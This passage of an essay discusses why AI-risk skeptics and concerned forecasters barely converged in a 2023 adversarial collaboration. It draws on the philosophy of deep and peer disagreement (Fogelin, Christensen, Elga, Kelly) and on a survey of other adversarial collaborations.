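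Treating peers' views as evidence is reasonable, but it can keep a disagreement going because each side judges the other's reliability partly by its conclusions about AI. A skeptic who thinks alignment researchers are wrong today has a reason to discount whatever they conclude in 2030, and a concerned person can discount superforecasters in the same way. Each side then loses information that might have corrected it.

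### Deep disagreement

The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that some disagreements can't be settled by argument. People who argue normally share many background beliefs and ways of deciding what counts as a good reason. In a deep disagreement, they differ about those commitments, so neither can give a reason that the other is bound to accept. Fogelin thought this could happen even between open-minded people, and that stubbornness alone didn't make a disagreement deep.

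Parts of the AI dispute resemble this, in that each side's best reply can look to the other like a failure to reply. Rosenberg and colleagues expect concerned readers of their report to be disappointed that it contains so few specific refutations and that skeptics so often just repeat that the distant future is hard to predict. Skeptical readers may be just as frustrated to find theoretical arguments without a concrete account of how the threat would unfold.

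But the two groups shared much more than Fogelin's account would suggest. Both were willing to express their views as probabilities, revise inconsistent forecasts and name events that would change their minds. They accepted that theoretical arguments and historical comparisons can each mislead. Most people on both sides agreed that a positive METR finding would be relevant. Their deep disagreement seems to be about how much weight to give different kinds of reasons, not whether those reasons count. Evidence could still bring the groups together, although it might have to be much stronger than anything they could exchange in eight weeks.

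### Whether they should have met halfway

Philosophers also disagree about what people should do when someone equally able and well informed reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that if they are equally good at arithmetic, neither should stay confident in their own answer. Adam Elga likewise argues that people should give such a peer's view as much weight as their own.

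This advice is ambiguous when applied to AI risk. The midpoint between 0.1% and 25% is about 12.6% if one averages the probabilities, but about 1.8% if one averages the log odds. The choice of scale also affects which side looks more stubborn. One can see this by modelling each group's final median as a weighted average of the two starting medians.

| | Weight the concerned group gave the skeptics | Weight the skeptics gave the concerned group |
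|---|---|---|
| Averaging percentage points | 20% | 0.08% |
| Averaging log odds | 5% | 3% |

The skeptics appear to have ignored their opponents when movement is measured in percentage points, but in log odds neither group moved much and the difference between them is small. The weights are only a rough guide, because some of the concerned group's movement came from news about regulation. Both groups also knew before the project that intelligent people disagreed with them, so they may already have adjusted their starting forecasts somewhat.

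Thomas Kelly rejects the idea that peers must always move halfway toward each other's view, because it gives too little weight to the evidence they started with. If one person has judged that evidence correctly and the other has misjudged it, Kelly thinks the first has less reason to change their view. The other's opinion still carries some weight, but it doesn't cancel the original evidence. On this view, a skeptic could justifiably stay near 0.1%, or a concerned person near 25%, if that person had weighed the arguments correctly. But both feel they have done so, and they can find out who is right only by returning to the arguments that failed to settle the matter.

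Elga's view also allows people to keep their opinions in messy disputes. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither side regards the other as equally likely to be right. The same is true of people who disagree about AI risk if they also disagree about historical comparisons, theoretical arguments and how well governments respond to danger.

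Christensen limits this defence by arguing that people should set aside their own reasoning about the disputed question when they judge whether an opponent is reliable. A skeptic therefore can't dismiss alignment researchers just because their estimates are high, and the same applies to a concerned person who rejects superforecasters just because theirs are low. Both need independent grounds, such as the other side's forecasting record or knowledge of the subject.

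Those grounds don't clearly favor either side. Superforecasters have better records on general questions, and alignment researchers know more about AI, but experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament have been about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far. Both groups therefore have reason to take each other's estimates more seriously than they did, but they don't have to converge on one number, especially if different starting assumptions can be reasonable.

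### What happens in other adversarial collaborations

The small movement in 2023 is less surprising given the results of similar projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

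Scholars rarely abandoned their theories, and more often learned when each theory worked. One said the studies showed when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did. A neutral arbiter who had overseen several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely. The arbiter thought the results hadn't warranted it, because both sides had usually exaggerated a little.

No respondent said that the results favored their opponent more than themselves, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. Isch and colleagues suggest that people may have interpreted the results in their own favor, or that those who did well were more willing to answer the survey. All the respondents came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, and the survey relied on their memories instead of measuring their beliefs before and after. The true rate of belief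 change could therefore be higher or lower than 34%.

More people changed their answers in the AI project, where 15 of the 22 participants revised their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing error. Eleven moved toward the other side. But a forecaster can record a change as small as 25% to 24%, which a scholar asked about their beliefs might not think worth mentioning.

The projects also differed in how much new evidence participants saw. The scholars in Isch and colleagues' survey had usually designed experiments together and seen the results. The 2023 participants agreed on questions that would mostly be answered by 2030, but their project ended before then. If scholars often keep their theories even after seeing the results of new experiments, it isn't surprising that people kept their forecasts when they had almost no new data. Rosenberg and colleagues would like to repeat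 their project on another subject with an equally large disagreement, which would show whether people are unusually hard to persuade about AI risk or behave this way whenever the decisive evidence is years away.
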